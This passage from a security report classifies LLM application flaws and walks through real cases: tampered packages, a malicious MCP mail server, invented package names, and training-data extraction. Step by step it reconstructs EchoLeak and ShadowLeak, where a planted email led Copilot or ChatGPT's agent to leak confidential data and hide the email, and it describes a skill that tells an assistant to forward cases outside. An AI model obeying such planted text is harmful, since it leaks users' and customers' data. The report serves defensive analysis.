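| Official container images | Safe | Compromised |

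A customer who switched to the container images after March would have been exposed in October. PyPI recommends digital attestations, which let users notice when a release did not come through a project's usual process. Attestations could have revealed the March versions but probably not the October one, which came through the usual process. Two other measures help in both cases. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of each package, so a new release isn't installed until a developer chooses it. A cooldown tells the installer to ignore versions less than, say, three days old, although it can delay urgent security fixes.

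The malware in October ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM, according to Microsoft's analysis in Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. An investigator who checked only whether the shop's assistant had called LiteLLM could wrongly conclude that an infected computer was clean. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. Installing a clean version would not have stopped the attacker from using stolen credentials, so anyone affected also had to replace every key the computer could reach.

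For the shop, either incident would be a supply-chain flaw that caused a data leak without involving the model. For LiteLLM's staff, the March incident was also a supply-chain flaw, because they had installed a bad version of Trivy. The October incident began with their own failure to revoke a key, so their report should name that failure as the flaw.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It let AI assistants send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark had its own server of that name on GitHub but had not published it on npm. According to Koi, the security company that found the attack, the developer copied Postmark's code and, in version 1.0.16, added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email.

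The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17. Those dates don't fit a long deception, although Koi describes a tool that earned users' trust before it became malicious, and Postmark's *Security Alert* mentions trust built over 15 versions. People more likely trusted the familiar name than the package's two-day record.

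The scale is also uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads represented organisations actively using the tool and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download count was measured, and downloads also come from automated systems. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been harmless versions.

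This flaw belongs under supply chain, MCP and data leakage. It isn't prompt injection, because the model correctly asked for an email to be sent and the server's code added the extra recipient. An employee who approved each call would have seen only the intended address. Pinning the tool's description would not have helped, because the attack didn't need to change it. A lock file would have protected anyone who had installed an earlier version and kept it. A three-day cooldown would only have delayed the attack, because the public record of the malware, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), did not appear until September 26, nine days after the bad version. The shop could have caught the copies by checking the mail service's own log for unexpected recipients. Removing the package from npm did not stop it from running on computers that already had it.

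### Package names that models invent

Suppose one of the shop's developers asks a coding assistant for a program that resizes screenshots, and the answer includes a command to install a package whose name the model made up. If nobody has registered that name, the installation fails. But if an attacker has noticed that models tend to suggest it and has registered it, the command installs the attacker's code. This attack is called *slopsquatting*.

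*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) examined 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models and 21.7% of those suggested by open-source models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov repeated the test with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Across 199,840 answers, the share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. These rates are close to those of the best commercial models in 2024. The gap between open and closed models had disappeared, though the test included only one open model. Stronger models have since come out, and the study did not cover agents that can look up a package before recommending it, so the rates may be too high for a current coding agent.

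They are probably too low for small models that run on a developer's own computer. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Giving the models retrieved information lowered the rate to 11.5%.

Careless counting can inflate these rates. The 24.7% would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python as missing packages. The name a Python program imports can also differ from the name of the package that provides it, so correct code can appear to use an invented package. Churilov first reported 127 names that all five models invented, then corrected this to 104, mostly by removing such cases.

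A name that several models invent is more useful to an attacker, because one registration can reach customers of several AI companies. Attackers don't seem to be registering many of these names, though. Within about six months, people had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study. At least one of those packages contained malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. Churilov also published the list of shared names by accident and saw no increase in registrations. This is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe, because the study was too small to detect anything less than a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

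Checking that a package exists is a poor defence, because the attack begins when somebody registers the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong package names that small local models produced already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Checking against a list of packages the shop has approved would be more dependable.

When a model suggests a package that doesn't exist, the suggestion is only a model error, which OWASP would call misinformation. Once an attacker registers the name and a developer installs the package, the flaw also belongs under supply chain. It isn't prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't have to send the model anything.

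### Skills and instruction files

Suppose the shop downloads a skill that teaches its assistant to write polite refund emails. The skill includes an instruction to send a copy of each case to an outside address for "quality review", and the assistant follows it. This is a supply-chain flaw because the instruction arrived in a downloaded component, and it is also prompt injection because it works by redirecting the assistant. Both labels are useful because they lead to different repairs. The shop can prevent a repeat by reviewing skills and pinning their versions, and it can limit the damage from any skill by restricting the mail tool.

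The authority test needs care here because the shop gave the skill's author some authority by installing the skill. The author may tell the assistant how to word an apology, but not where to send customers' orders. If the skill merely gives bad advice on apologies, it is a poor component but not a prompt injection.

Some skills also contain scripts. If a script steals keys when the agent runs it, the mechanism is ordinary malware, as in the LiteLLM case. A malware scanner might catch the script but miss the paragraph about quality review, which is plain English.

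Instruction files can arrive without anyone choosing them. A developer at the shop might copy a stranger's project to look for a bug, and a coding agent might then read the project's instruction file and obey it. Indirect prompt injection is the better main label here because the developer only wanted to examine the project, so the file was content for the agent to read, like a web page. If the shop adopts the project as part of its own software, the supply chain label applies too.

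Chu puts malicious MCP servers in an "ecosystem" layer, separate from the layer for running tools, even when the attack works through instructions in a tool description. This classifies the attack by how the server arrived. Classifying by mechanism would put the same attack under prompt injection, so a count of supply-chain attacks can depend on the classification method.

### The narrow and broad readings

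How the word "vulnerable" is read makes a larger difference to the counts. A narrow reading limits the supply chain class to components that somebody made malicious or tampered with, while a broad reading adds every ordinary bug in a component that somebody else wrote. Singh and colleagues come close to the narrow reading when they summarise OWASP's entry as compromised plugins, APIs or dependencies. They match it with CWE-829 (including functionality from an untrusted source) and CWE-494 (downloading code without checking its integrity).

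| Case | State on arrival | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Malicious | Yes | Yes |
| Package registered under an invented name to spread malware | Malicious | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Tampered with | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-30623, which lets a logged-in user choose a command | Vulnerable | No | Yes |
| Langroid, which ran model-written calculations as code | Vulnerable | No | Yes |
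| The shop's own staff page, which ran scripts from subject lines | Not from another party | No | No |

Three cases count as supply-chain cases under the narrow reading and five under the broad one. The difference would be much greater in a database of software flaws, because most entries describe unintentional mistakes in packages that other people install. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* uses the broad reading, and probably few of its 529 cases would qualify under the narrow one.

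Annotators can also fail to apply either the broad or the narrow reading consistently. Shifat and colleagues labelled 100 advisories, all concerning open-source packages, and put 44 under supply chain. Under a consistent broad reading, all 100 would belong there. The same flaw in a third-party library could therefore get the label from one annotator and not from another.

Using the broad reading as a label can hide how a flaw works. If the shop records the Langroid flaw only as "supply chain", the developers may update the package and never check where else their own code runs a model's output.

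Replacing the single label with "supply chain, malicious", "supply chain, tampered with" or "supply chain, vulnerable" lets anyone count the cases under either reading. It also shows what to do first. If a package is vulnerable, the shop should install the fixed version and check whether anyone exploited the flaw. If a malicious or tampered package has already run, the shop should assume that the attacker has its keys. The label also affects who should receive the report. LiteLLM's maintainers could help remove the tampered versions, but a report to postmark-mcp's author would have gone to the attacker.

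## Data leakage: what escapes and by which route

The tampered LiteLLM versions stole keys from people's computers, and postmark-mcp copied users' emails to a stranger. Both incidents belong under data leakage, but that label covers only the harm, so the report also needs to state where the data was and how it got out. A leak can happen without a coding mistake. SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026) also attributes leaks to design choices, such as how much context a model receives and what an agent has permission to do.

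The grid pairs five places where an application keeps data with five routes by which the data can escape. Entries that begin with "Shop" are invented. The others involve real products, mostly in researchers' tests. Blank cells have no good example.

| Where the data was | The answer | A fetched link | A tool call | Size or timing of traffic | Staff pasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Commercial models: whole books | | | | |
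| Context window | A Twitter bot: its instructions | ChatGPT for macOS: conversations | Shop: one customer's email forwarded to another | 28 models: the topic of a question | Shop: an answer copied into a private chatbot account |
| Memory | Shop: a note about one customer quoted to another | Shop: a note hidden in an image's address | Shop: a note emailed to the wrong person | | |
| Logs | Shop: an LLM that searches the logs quotes an address | | | | Shop: a log pasted into a chatbot to find a bug |
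| Document store | Shop: a salary review quoted to the wrong employee | Copilot Cowork: download links for a user's files | Claude Cowork: a user's files | | Shop: a closed case pasted into a chatbot for translation |

The row records where the data was before the incident began. Nearly everything a model leaks passes through the context window, so recording the context window instead would put most leaks in one row and hide which store needs attention.

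### Training text recovered from the weights

A model has *memorised* a passage if its weights encode it, and *extraction* means getting the model to reproduce it. Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated extraction in 2021. The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it writes the other 50 exactly.

That test works poorly on chatbots, which don't simply continue a text. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly. The model eventually began producing other text, a small part of which was copied directly from its training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times as often under this attack as in normal use.

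In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked the model to continue. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of the continuation requests |
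|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and the attack failed on all four. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1's low figure reflects refusals as well as memory. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals.

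Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though they mainly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised. Models memorise text more readily when the training data contains many copies of it. The results are therefore weak evidence that a model would reproduce a customer's email that appeared only once in its training data.

Refusals can hide memorised text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of other books. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from a book. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

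The 85–90% figure is easy to misread because it counts any run of at least five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts per passage. The models trained on Murakami covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of that coverage, or roughly 3% of the text, came from runs of 50 words or more. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of that length.

An access check on the shop's document store can't prevent this kind of leak, because the text is in the model and anyone who may use the model can ask for it. Filtering the model's answers helps but leaves the text in the model. The provider can remove it dependably only by training a model without it. If the leaked text is a password or key, revoking it is a quicker fix. SC Media reports that an audit by Truffle Security found over 12,000 live keys and other credentials in open training datasets.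 Their owners could revoke them without knowing whether any model had memorised them.

*Membership inference* reveals less, because the attacker already has a record and only tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If that data came from a clinic for one illness, a correct "yes" discloses that the person in the record is a patient there. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) scaled up one of the strongest known attacks, which compares the target model with reference models that the attacker trains. In practical settings, the attack gave a random training record a higher score than a random outside record less than 70% of the time (an AUC below 0.7), while guessing would achieve 50%. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about much larger ones.

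Extracting a long passage also proves membership, since a model can't memorise text that was never in its training data. But someone who learns that a record was in the data may still be unable to extract it.

### Hidden context

Customers aren't supposed to see the shop's system prompt, tool descriptions or retrieved policies. OWASP's 2026 entry, Hidden Context Exposure, covers all three, while the 2025 entry it replaced covered only system prompts. Invicti explains that the old name suggested an attacker would learn only the developers' instructions. A tool's description may be more useful to an attacker than the prompt, because it shows which actions to aim for. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover hidden context and to treat none of it as secret.

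SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* rates the severity of a leak from informational, if the leaked text contains no secrets or security-relevant logic, to critical, if it contains credentials or the application relies on its secrecy to decide what each user may do. In one example, a support chatbot's prompt contains the code for the top tier of customers, so an attacker who reads the prompt can pose as a top-tier customer.

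### A leaked prompt with no secrets

People disagree about whether a leaked system prompt is a vulnerability if it contains no secrets. MITRE's definition requires something to exploit, and developers who follow OWASP's advice never relied on the prompt staying hidden. However, the text can help an attacker plan. For example, a customer who learns that employees review refunds over $50 can ask for $49 to avoid review.

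One way to rate a leaked prompt is to imagine that the shop had published it on its website. If readers could then do something they shouldn't, the vulnerability is in whatever lets them do it. If the prompt tells the assistant to skip the photo requirement for anyone who quotes a staff code, the flaw is that a phrase in an email replaces an access check. Hiding the prompt better would only delay the flaw's discovery. If the prompt contains only the tone of voice and the public returns policy, publishing it would change nothing, and the leak should be rated "informational".

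The $49 refund is harder to classify. Knowing the threshold saves the customer some guessing, but she could have found it by trying different amounts. The shop should fix the weak limit and treat the leak as making that weakness easier to exploit.

This test ignores commercial value. A company that spent months writing a prompt may lose an advantage if a competitor copies it, even if no attack becomes easier. That loss of confidential information belongs under data leakage. But the company can't reliably prevent this leak while the model has to read the prompt, so it should keep anything valuable in code that the model never sees.

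An investigator should also check the route before closing the report. If a planted email made the assistant send its harmless prompt to a stranger, the leaked text matters less than the fact that a stranger's email can trigger the mail tool, because an attacker could use the same route to request order histories.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not their length. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending tokens as the model produces them, and each encrypted piece is as long as its contents plus a constant. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used the size and timing of these pieces to guess what people were asking about. Their attacker can watch the network, as an internet provider or someone on a café's wifi might, but can't decrypt anything. The two Microsoft researchers tested 28 models in four steps:

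1. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to every model.
2. They mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora.
3. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted pieces and the gaps between them.
4. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations, then tested them on phrasings left out of the training.

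Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if it ranks every money-laundering conversation above all the others. The paper's results table lists scores of at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models, although its text gives the number above 98% as 17. The lowest score was 71.2%, for an Amazon model.

Almost half of the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, far more than is realistic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the results for 10,000 unrelated conversations per relevant one. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could identify a fifth of the relevant conversations with no false alarms (100% precision).

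That projection depends on a small sample. The published figures fit a test set of about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. A single false alarm among them would correspond to 4.27 in every 10,000. If the classifier caught half of the relevant conversations, its precision would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%, which is the figure the paper reports for four models at that setting. A projected precision of 100% therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms on this test set, and most of its alarms could still be false in real traffic. The study is strong evidence that topics leak, but weaker evidence that someone could pick out rare conversations from a whole country's traffic. An attacker who watched one person over many conversations could be more certain.

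The tested defences lowered the score without eliminating the leak. Random padding reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9% for a version of GPT-4o mini. Sending five tokens at a time reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8% in another test of the same model, but worked much better on most other models. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025. Some other providers declined to, and several never responded.

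McDonald and Bar Or also describe earlier research that reconstructed answers from token lengths in the traffic, and an attack on services that share a cache between customers. On those services, an unusually quick response suggests that somebody else has recently sent a similar prompt. Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent this second attack, but padding wouldn't.

### How the route decides the fix

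A repair for one route often does nothing about another, even when the same customer's data is at stake.

| Leak | Repair that would fail | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model recites memorised text | Access checks on the document store | Retrain without the text; filter answers in the meantime |
| The staff page loads an image whose address contains an order history | A filter on the wording of answers | Stop the page from loading outside images |
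| The assistant emails an order history to a stranger | Blocking outside images | Restrict the recipients and the orders it can open |
| An eavesdropper guesses the topic from traffic | Stronger encryption | Pad the answer or send it in larger pieces |
| An employee pastes a case into a private chatbot account | Any change to the assistant | Provide an approved service and restrict others |

In the second row, the browser may send the data before the employee starts reading the answer. In the last row, the shop's assistant isn't involved, and the customer's text ends up in another company's context window and perhaps its logs. Vectra AI's *GenAI security explained* says that 47% of users get around company controls by using personal accounts, but that figure doesn't show how many of them paste in anything confidential.

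Checking who is logged in can also miss a leak through the answer. A talk at OWASP's 2026 US conference covers users who have the right permissions but get answers drawn from the wrong material, for example after switching files mid-conversation. If an employee at the shop opens a second case in the same session, the assistant could put the first customer's address in its reply to the second customer. The shop should clear the context between cases and test for leaks when an employee switches cases.

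### Testing the grid against OWASP's 21 risks

OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* (2026), a guide published in March, covers data security risks from training data to final outputs, which makes it a useful check on the grid. Six of the 21 risks it lists are not leaks. Four concern corrupted, unreliable or unavailable data, and two concern governance and legal compliance. Most of the other 15 fit the grid, but five suggest changes to it.

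| Risk | What the grid leaves out | Change |
|---|---|---|
| DSGAI12 Unsafe Natural-Language Data Gateways | Databases that the model queries | Add a row for connected systems |
| DSGAI10 Synthetic Data, Anonymization & Transformation Pitfalls | Data prepared for training or sharing | Add a row for datasets |
| DSGAI13 Vector Store Platform Data Security | Someone who copies the store without using the application | Add a column for direct access |
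| DSGAI19 Human-in-the-Loop & Labeler Overexposure | Reviewers who see more than their work requires | Use the same column |
| DSGAI15 Over-Broad Context Windows & Prompt Over-Sharing | A model provider that receives more than it needs | Widen "a tool call" to "a call to another service" |

The toaster leak belongs in the row for connected systems because the order histories were on the orders server. The Cursor experiment belongs there too, because the stolen login keys were on the user's own computer. Stolen model weights and the log file that too many people can open would go in the column for direct access.

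Attacks under DSGAI18, Inference & Data Reconstruction, may not give the attacker an exact copy of the data. Membership inference and Whisper Leak fit the existing cells, but they only let the attacker infer something about the data. Embedding inversion reconstructs the data, possibly with errors. A report should state whether the attacker obtained an inference, a reconstruction or a copy, since a guessed topic, unlike a copied email, may be wrong.

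The 21 DSGAI categories can't replace the grid, because some are based on a place, some on a route and some on a cause. The toaster leak could go under DSGAI01 (Sensitive Data Leakage) or DSGAI06 (Tool, Plugin & Agent Data Exchange Risks). The shop's developers couldn't tell from either category that the data came from the orders server and left through the mail tool.

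## Labelling and rating a flaw that spans several classes

The toaster leak fits four of the nine classes and at least three entries on OWASP's LLM list. Many ticketing systems have one field for the type of flaw and one for its severity, so somebody has to choose a main label and a severity score. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real example of the same problem, and enough about it is public to trace the attack from start to finish.

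### EchoLeak from the email to the leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data through it by sending an employee a single email. Microsoft fixed the service in May and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on June 11. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public information:

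1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. A filter for such instructions misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter. The search retrieves the email along with confidential material, and both enter the prompt.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes an answer with an image link. The link's address contains confidential data. A filter for outside links misses it.
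4. The page that displays the answer loads the image automatically.
5. The page may contact only approved domains, but one of them belongs to a Microsoft service that fetches other addresses on request. This service passes the data to the attacker's server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee only has to use Copilot as usual. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024. In that case, a malicious email also made Copilot produce a link containing private data, but the victim had to click it.

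The table lists each step's class, OWASP entry and fix. The OWASP entries come from Reddy and Gujral, converted from the 2023 edition to the 2026 edition.

| Step | Class | OWASP entry | Fix that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The email arrives | Prompt injection | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | Detect and remove the instructions |
| 2. The search retrieves it | Retrieval | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | Answer internal questions from internal sources only |
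| 3. The answer contains the link | Tools (output handling) | LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | Remove every outside link and image from answers |
| 4. The page loads the image | Data leakage | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Stop loading outside images |
| 5. The approved service relays the data | Data leakage, through an ordinary web flaw | LLM02:2026 and LLM10:2026 | Make the service refuse unknown addresses |

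Classifying the second step as excessive agency is debatable. Copilot has to search email to do its job, but it went too far by using both a stranger's email and confidential files for the same answer.

The five fixes are not equally dependable. Reddy and Gujral expect that tagging outside text would stop the model from obeying it, but they ran no experiments, and a tag is only more text in the prompt. Code can enforce the other four fixes whatever the model does, but enforcing the one for the second step would stop Copilot from combining a client's email with the company's own notes unless the employee asked it to.

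A similar attack can need a different fix. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a malicious email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The service itself sent the request, so blocking images in the user's browser would not have stopped the leak. The company's monitoring could also have missed it.

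### Three rules for choosing the main label

An organisation could base the main label on the first entry point, the root cause or the final harm. EchoLeak gets a different label under each rule.

| Rule | Main label | Who it serves best | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry point | Prompt injection | Incident responders | Search mailboxes for the email and see who else received it |
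| Root cause | Improper output handling | Developers | Find the code to change |
| Final harm | Data leakage | Risk managers | Work out what data left and who needs to know |

The root cause is the hardest to agree on. Aim Security called EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", meaning that outside text led the model to misuse internal data. Microsoft recorded the weakness as injection. In the table, the root cause is the earliest mistake that developers could have reliably corrected without giving up the feature. Nobody can yet reliably stop a model from following planted instructions, and separating outside mail from internal files would have made Copilot less useful. The earliest mistake that fits the definition is therefore allowing the link in Copilot's answer.

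According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, Microsoft's own record labels the flaw by harm in its title ("Information Disclosure Vulnerability") and by mechanism in its description ("Ai command injection"). The record lists the weakness as CWE-74, the general entry for injection, but in August 2025 INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) listed it as CWE-77, command injection. This change alone would lower later counts of command injection.

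It is best to keep a separate field for each of the three. If a system allows only one, the root cause is usually the best choice, because a ticket is mainly meant to get something repaired. An organisation that counts its flaws over time should also write down its rule for choosing a label and keep to it.

### How often the labels overlap

Shifat and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the choice of rule could change such counts. They searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. After reading about each package, they excluded 35 advisories (12%) because the packages had little to do with language models. They drew 100 of the remaining 260 at random, and two of the researchers independently labelled each one using OWASP's 2025 list.

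| Label | Advisories | Most frequent partner |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Excessive agency (12) |
| Excessive agency | 20 | Supply chain (12) |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Output handling and excessive agency (10 each) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | Supply chain (8) |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Disclosure and poisoning (2 each) |
| Improper output handling | 12 | Prompt injection (10) |
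| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Supply chain and unbounded consumption (2 each) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | None |

No advisory was labelled as system prompt leakage or misinformation. A rule for choosing one label matters only for the 37 advisories that have several. If the researchers had labelled these only by entry point, at least 10 of the 12 output-handling cases would probably have become prompt injection. Labelling them only by root cause could have cut the number of prompt injection cases from 18 to 5 or fewer.

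Before discussing their differences, the two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator gave the supply chain label to 44 of the 100 advisories at random, both would say yes about 19% of the time (0.44 × 0.44) and no about 31% of the time (0.56 × 0.56), so they would agree by chance about 51% of the time. If they actually agreed on 88 advisories, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.76. For a label this common, a kappa of 0.76 means the annotators disagree on about one advisory in eight.

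Shifat and colleagues also report 0.95 on another measure, Gwet's AC1, which tends to be higher when most answers are the same. Most of OWASP's ten labels don't apply to a given advisory, so the annotators had many easy chances to agree on "no". Neither measure shows that the labels are correct, because two annotators can agree and still apply "supply chain" inconsistently, as they seem to have done in this study.

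The underlying coding mistakes were mostly familiar. Code injection (CWE-94) appeared 24 times in the 295 advisories, while command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) each appeared 22 times. Among the 100 labelled advisories, excessive agency appeared most often with command injection. This overlap is a good reason to record both a CWE number and an OWASP entry.

The study can't show how common each class is in AI applications generally. Advisories on open-source packages leave out private systems such as the shop's and hosted services such as Copilot, so EchoLeak would not have been in the sample. Gaps in the advisories may also explain the two labels with no cases, since people seldom publish an advisory about a chatbot's wrong answer. The counts also don't measure attacks, because an advisory can describe a flaw that nobody has exploited.

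### What a CVSS score assumes

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on answers to a standard set of questions. The questions cover how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it needs, whether a user has to do something, and how much it harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 high, and from 9.0 critical.

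People can answer the questions differently. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, both under version 3.1. They agreed on how easy the attack was, which contributed 3.9 points. Microsoft gave 4.7 points for harm because it judged that the attack could also alter some data and that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. Version 3.1 multiplies the total by 1.08 when damage spreads, so Microsoft's score was 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7), or 9.3. The NVD made neither judgement and gave 3.6 points for harm, so its score was 3.9 + 3.6, or 7.5. A company that repairs critical flaws before high ones would repair EchoLeak sooner if it used Microsoft's score.

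Repeatability is a bigger problem for AI applications. Both organisations rated the attack's complexity as low, which in version 3.1 means the attacker can expect repeatable success. But prompt injection often succeeds only some of the time, and the score does not include its success rate.

Version 4.0 partly fixes this by rating attack requirements separately. These are present when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control or may take several attempts. But the only possible values are "none" and "present", so an attack that works 1% of the time can get the same score as one that works 90% of the time.

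A CVSS score also doesn't measure current risk. EchoLeak still has a score of 9.3, although Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), says that the company had fully fixed it, that customers didn't need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited it. Even a system designed to predict exploitation can mislead. In November 2026, 18 months after Microsoft fixed the service, GCVE's record still listed a 7% chance of EchoLeak being exploited within 30 days.

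### What AIVSS adds

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS score for the features of an agent. SANS, a security training organisation, reports the view of Ken Huang, who chairs the project, that CVSS can't measure the non-deterministic nature of agents. The version used here is 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced in March. An earlier version averaged the CVSS score with a score for the agent. Version 0.8 instead starts from the CVSS score and adds part of the distance to 10:

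Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. *M* is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. The OWASP guide requires a CVSS 4.0 score, so neither of EchoLeak's version 3.1 scores is a valid input.

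### Scoring the toaster leak

Most of the CVSS metrics for the toaster leak are easy to score. Anyone can send the email, so the attacker needs no login. An employee has to open a case, which counts as passive user interaction. The harm to confidentiality is low because the attacker gets one customer's orders at a time and can't choose whose. Attack requirements are harder to score. The attack works only if another customer writes about a toaster and the model follows the planted text, so the best answer is "present". Some scorers would still choose "none", much as Microsoft and the NVD rated EchoLeak's complexity as low.

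The ten AIVSS factors also require some judgement.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | The assistant sends email without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can read and write, but has no broad administrative tools |
| Natural language | 1 | Ordinary text leads directly to tool calls |
| Context | 1 | It acts on emails, documents, orders and notes |
| Non-determinism | 1 | The same email can produce different actions |
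| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show the calls, but not reliably the reasons |
| Persistence | 1 | The complaint stays in the document store |
| Changing identity | 0 | It uses fixed accounts |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its tools or instructions |

The total is 6. Because the attack has already happened and nothing limits it yet, *T* and *M* are both 1.

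| | Requirements "present" | Requirements "none" |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 2.3 (low) | 5.3 (medium) |
| AIVSS uplift | 7.7 × 0.6 = 4.6 | 4.7 × 0.6 = 2.8 |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 6.9 (medium) | 8.1 (high) |

Under AIVSS, the disputed answer changes the score by 1.2 points instead of 3.0, but it still changes the severity band. A small change to one factor would also do so. If a scorer gave the assistant's tools 1 instead of 0.5, the score would rise from 6.9 to 7.3, which is high.

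The uplift is most useful for choosing a repair. OWASP advises that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, restricting the agent will reduce the risk more than fixing the underlying flaw. That advice fits the toaster leak, where restricting the mail and order tools is the dependable repair.

AIVSS doesn't solve the problem of attacks that work only sometimes. Like CVSS, it has no field for a success rate, so a reader can't recover the rate from either score. AIVSS also treats unpredictability as an extra danger. In the first column, its non-determinism factor adds about 0.8 points, while the same unpredictability helped lower the CVSS score to 2.3. Adding points makes some sense because unpredictable behaviour is harder to test and rule out, but being less reliable doesn't make an attack more severe.

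The formula also does not separate urgent flaws well from less urgent ones. All ten of OWASP's worked examples come out high or critical, including one that starts from a CVSS score of 2.1. Strong mitigations multiply the score by 0.67, which limits every flaw to 6.7. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 can therefore be rated medium, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report results. For now, AIVSS is more useful as a checklist of what makes an agent dangerous than as a way to rank repairs.

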